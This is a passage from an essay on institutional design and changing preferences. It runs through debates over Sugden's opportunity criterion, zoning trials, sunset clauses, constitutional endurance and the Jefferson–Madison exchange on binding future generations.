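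Sugden replies in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* by asking the reader to imagine choosing where to do the weekly shopping. One shop is a well-stocked supermarket, and the other sells a few exotic products the shopper has never tried. He argues that most people would care more about getting what they want than about learning to want something new, and that anyone who does want to cultivate new tastes can pay to do so. Sugden accepts that some people want outside help in resisting addictive products, for example, but he considers these cases exceptional. He adds that a market that sells restraints will also sell ways of escaping them, so some restraints work only if the law forbids certain transactions.

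That argument is convincing for groceries but less so for schools, which are partly meant to influence what children will come to care about. Anyone who helps choose a curriculum has to think about which preferences are worth acquiring.

Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, doubts that opportunity can replace preference. Sugden can say that one menu offers more opportunity than another only if the first includes everything on the second. Neither the ban nor the staged building rule passes this test, because the staged rule adds flats but removes a street that everyone expects to last. To decide which offers more, the town has to ask how much people care about the flats and the street, which brings preferences back in. Fumagalli gives another case in which extra options hurt people. If everyone gains the option to cheat, a group that had been cooperating may end up worse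 off.

Sugden has suggested real income as a rough measure of opportunity where markets are competitive. Fumagalli replies that markets often aren't competitive. Income also doesn't capture opportunities that individuals can't buy, such as living under a different zoning code. In a later response to critics, Sugden maintains that opportunity comes before welfare in a contract argument, and he extends his standard to compare the opportunities different economic regimes provide.

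Cordasco largely avoids the problem of measurement, because he values an option by how likely a person is to want it and how much it would then matter to her. His argument is still about preferences, including ones she doesn't yet have. The drawback is that somebody has to guess what those preferences will be.

### Rules that shape the values people judge them by

Guessing what people will want is harder if the rules themselves influence it. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) draws on experiments, anthropology, psychology and history to argue that economic institutions help form people's tastes, values and dispositions. In an experiment reported in *Endogenous Social Preferences* (Carpenter, 2005), people showed less concern for others in more anonymous settings, and market competition reduced that concern further. *Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes,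 2011) surveys 50 experimental studies and finds that financial incentives commonly affect people's ethical and altruistic motives, sometimes weakening and sometimes strengthening them. Similarly, Dold and Lewis say that institutions can strengthen citizens' concern for others by signaling trust in them, and weaken it by signaling distrust.

A study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, published in 2000, suggests that a reversible rule may have effects that outlast it. Several day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. When the centres dropped the fine, lateness did not return to its old level in the weeks that followed.

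Suppose that under a ban Ana would have only a 0.05 chance of coming to want flats, because she would never know anyone who lived in one. Under the staged rule, with flats around the corner and friends in some of them, the chance would be 0.3. Her expected lock-in loss under the ban is then 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, less than the 6 she gives up under the staged rule, so she should vote for the ban. If the chance under the ban were also 0.3, her expected loss would be 15, and she should vote for the staged rule. The ban comes out ahead because it would keep her from learning what flats could offer her.

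This is a serious problem for a purely prudential argument. A government that kept its citizens from hearing of any other way of life would almost eliminate their expected lock-in losses. Cordasco can reply that people should protect the conditions that let them recognise new options, including freedom of inquiry. But if a rule reliably prevents Ana from ever wanting an option, it isn't clear what she loses by never having the chance to recognise it.

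Two better replies draw on reasons she may already have. First, she may care now about how she comes to hold her values, as Buchanan and Schubert both assume, and not want to be content merely because the town hid the alternatives from her. Second, she may think she could be wrong about what she owes people like Ben. A rule that kept her from meeting anyone it had excluded would remove some of the evidence she would need to correct herself, even if she never felt any loss. Neither reply works for someone who cares only about satisfying whatever desires she ends up with.

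She could also judge each rule twice, once by the values she would probably have under it and once by those she would have under its main rival. If the staged rule looked acceptable from both points of view and the ban from only one, that would count in favour of the staged rule. Often, though, each rule will look better to the people who grew up under it, so the comparison won't help her much in choosing between them.

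### Ways of life that need closure

Rules that keep options open also suit some ways of life better than others. Ana's neighbour would restore her slate roof only if she knew the street would last. A monastic order may want vows that its members cannot reconsider every five years, and a small religious community may not survive if its children grow up exposed to every alternative.

The United States Supreme Court decided such a case in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen, but Amish parents refused to send theirs after the eighth grade because they thought high school would draw them away from the community. The court sided with the parents. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that the court had not considered what the children themselves wanted, since a child who missed high school might never be able to become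 a pianist or an astronaut.

A defender of open rules can say that they let people close options for themselves. Monks can take vows, and Ana's neighbours can sign covenants not to build. A public ban would close the same options to people who hadn't chosen to give them up. Open rules are not neutral in their effects, but Rawls conceded that no institutions could be. The relevant comparison may be with closed rules, which usually leave dissenters with fewer alternatives.

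But private closure needs legal enforcement. If the courts will enforce a covenant for ever, Ana's neighbours can close the street to people who have not yet moved there, but if anyone can get out of it on request, it gives the woman with the slate roof no security. Sugden made much the same point about restraints that people can buy their way out of. The town could enforce covenants for, say, thirty years, and let them lapse unless the owners renewed them. That would protect a roof but not a lifelong vow. No time limit would remove the conflict in the Amish case, because the parents are trying to close options for someone else, at the age when she is least able to object.

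### A code for Ana and Ben

Cordasco's staged building rule would apply only in chosen places, and the town would renew it only after checking results it had agreed to measure. For example, the town might allow thirty flats a year along the main road for five years. Each year the town would publish rents, the number of free school places and how many old houses owners had pulled down.

Before building starts, Ana and Ben would have to agree on how to read these figures. If rents rise by 10%, Ana may conclude that the flats did not help, while Ben may say that rents would otherwise have risen by 20%. The town could choose similar towns for comparison in advance. This wouldn't prevent every argument, but it would stop either side from later picking the comparison that favoured it.

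Ending the permission after five years would still leave the town with up to 150 new flats. Builders who expect the permission to end have a reason to hurry, and may put up worse buildings, or more of them, than under a permanent rule. An annual limit prevents a rush at the end but doesn't ensure that the flats are well built.

A trial can also change who votes in its review. Suppose 520 voters would end the permission and 480 would renew it. If sixty adults move into the new flats and all want more of them, the town renews the permission by 540 votes to 520, although none of the original residents has changed her mind. Ben can fairly answer that under a ban those sixty people would have had no vote. Even so, Ana should not regard the review as a simple chance to withdraw her consent.

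Transferable development rights spread the burden differently. An owner who is allowed to build on her land can sell that right to somebody elsewhere, who can then build more than the code would otherwise allow. If Ana could put two flats in her garden, she might sell the right to a builder on the main road, who would add two flats to his block. She would be paid for leaving the garden alone, and Ben would still get more housing.

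Montgomery County in Maryland has used this method to protect farmland since 1980. It cut the number of houses that owners in its farming area could build from one for every five acres to one for every 25, but let them sell one building right for every five acres to builders in other parts of the county. The programme has preserved tens of thousands of acres. Its restrictions on the land are permanent, however, so part of a package meant to keep options open can close them. If Ana sold her right, no later owner of her house could build on the garden. A town that took Cordasco's argument seriously might lease the rights for a few decades, but a lease makes little sense when the flats built under it will stand much longer.

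### Do flexible constitutions last longer?

Only half of written constitutions survive for more than nineteen years, according to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. They assembled a historical dataset covering countries around the world to find out why. In an earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), they identified ambitious heads of government as a principal threat and found that wars and other crises also destabilise constitutions. Constitutions tend to last longer if they bring more groups into the process, cover more matters in detail and are easier to amend.

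When circumstances or values change, people who can amend a constitution have less reason to replace it. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton credited flexibility for the survival of Norway's constitution, which was then 200 years old. Of about 900 national constitutions ever enacted, only 14 had lasted 100 years.

Norway has also used amendments to correct its constitution. The 1814 constitution barred Jews from the country. Parliament removed that ban in 1851 and a similar ban on Jesuits in 1956. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in parliament, and a general election must take place between the proposal and the vote. This delay gives a passing mood time to fade, while still allowing later generations to remove the prejudices of earlier ones.

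The link between flexibility and survival is only limited evidence that flexibility helps constitutions last. Stable countries might find it easier to agree on amendments, and their stability would then explain both. Ginsburg and Melton also later found, in a study of 790 constitutions, that the formal rules did not help predict how often countries amended them. A country's habits of amendment seemed to matter more. The American constitution is very hard to amend but has outlasted almost all the others, partly because judges have kept reinterpreting it.

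A constitution can last because nobody dares to challenge it, so its durability doesn't show that it serves people well. For Cordasco's argument, it matters more whether people whose values change can get what they need without first overthrowing the rules. Norway is an encouraging example.

### Do reviews really happen?

A review date does not guarantee that anyone will examine a rule closely. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, within days of bombings in Birmingham, and set it to expire after six months. Parliament repeatedly renewed or replaced it for more than 25 years, until a permanent law took effect. In 2001 the US Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. It extended the other two several times before letting them lapse in 2020.

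Legislators may have renewed these powers because they examined them and found them useful. But politicians who let an anti-terrorism power lapse also risk being blamed for the next attack, and officials who have built their work around the power will defend it. Rules can also end without much of a review. The US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1994, and opponents did not have to repeal the ban because it expired in 2004, when its supporters could not get Congress to renew it.

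American states have tried reviewing whole agencies in this way. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, under which agencies close unless the legislature decides to keep them, and about three dozen states had such laws within a few years. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey found that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended theirs. Reviews took a lot of time, and legislators seldom wanted to close anything important. Texas has kept its system since 1977. A commission with its own staff examines each agency, usually every twelve years. It has abolished or merged dozens of agencies, but more often it changes how an agency works.

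These are a few prominent cases, so they can't show how often sunset clauses lead to serious reviews. But they suggest that Ana and Ben should decide before the trial begins who will carry out the review and who will pay for it. Ana and Ben also shouldn't expect a review to return the town to how it was before the trial. By the fifth year, builders, tenants and shopkeepers will have made plans that depend on the code, and the town will find it easier to adjust the permission than to end it.

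### Do uncertain drafters write fairer rules?

Social contract theorists hope that uncertainty will make people choose rules that suit everybody. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, looks for real rules that create such uncertainty. For example, a rule may require laws to be general, to last a long time, or to take effect only after a delay. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, a change that members of Congress make to their own pay cannot take effect until after the next election, when some of them may have lost their seats.

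Vermeule also reports that delegates at the American constitutional convention of 1787 appealed to uncertainty about their descendants. They argued that they should give fair consideration to all social classes, and to both large and small states, because their families would eventually spread among them. Yet the same convention barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. The delegates could imagine that their great-grandchildren would be poor, but had little reason to fear that any would be enslaved.

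In a broader study of courts, Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg examined the constitutions of 204 countries from 1781 to 2011 to find out why so many had given courts the power to strike down laws. Domestic electoral politics explained this best, which fits the idea that politicians who may lose the next election want a court to protect them when they are out of power. These politicians were unsure about their future position rather than their values. Nobody seems to have tested whether drafters who doubt their own future values write more open constitutions, which would be hard to do because politicians rarely admit to such doubts.

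Vermeule also warns that people who can't tell how a decision will affect them may stop taking part. If the code became so general that Ana couldn't tell what it would mean for her street, she might judge it more fairly, or she might skip the hearing.

### Binding people who never agreed

Even if everyone in town accepts the code, people who grow up there later will not have agreed to it. Thomas Jefferson raised this problem in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He thought the earth belonged to the living, and that one generation had no more right to bind the next than one country had to bind another. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time, and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force, and not of right".

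Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations could repeal laws they disliked. He replied that repeal is not equivalent to expiry, because supporters of repeal must assemble a majority and overcome factions, bribery and self-interested representatives, while those who like the old law need only obstruct them. This is still the best argument for having both the building permission and the protection of old streets lapse unless the town votes to renew them.

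Madison answered in February 1790. He feared that a government which expired so regularly would lose the respect that comes with age, and might leave periods with no government at all. He expected property to lose value as the laws protecting it neared their end. He also thought that some acts of the living create debts that their successors ought to share, because the successors enjoy the benefits. A town that borrows for sixty years to build a sewer can fairly leave part of the debt to the people who will use it in year fifty.

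Madison's deepest objection was about consent. If people are bound only by what they have expressly agreed to, even majority rule doesn't bind a newcomer until she accepts it, and every law would need everyone's agreement again whenever somebody came of age. So Madison relied on tacit assent, which people give by not objecting to laws they could change. This is more plausible when laws are fairly easy to change. A young woman who could end the town's building permission at the next review, and chooses not to, has in some sense accepted it. Someone who would need three-quarters of the voters to repeal a ban is much harder to describe as having accepted it.

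Elkins and colleagues found that about half of all constitutions had ended by Jefferson's limit, though often through crises rather than because a new generation calmly reconsidered them. Jefferson's arithmetic also fits a zoning code badly, because buildings outlast the rules that allowed them. A child who arrives in the year the town adopts the code will first vote on it at the fourth review, when she is twenty. If the town has renewed the permission each time, there may be 600 new flats by then. She can vote against the next 150 but will have to live with those already built. A ban on new flats would have left her free to replace the old houses, provided her parents had been able to find a home in the town.
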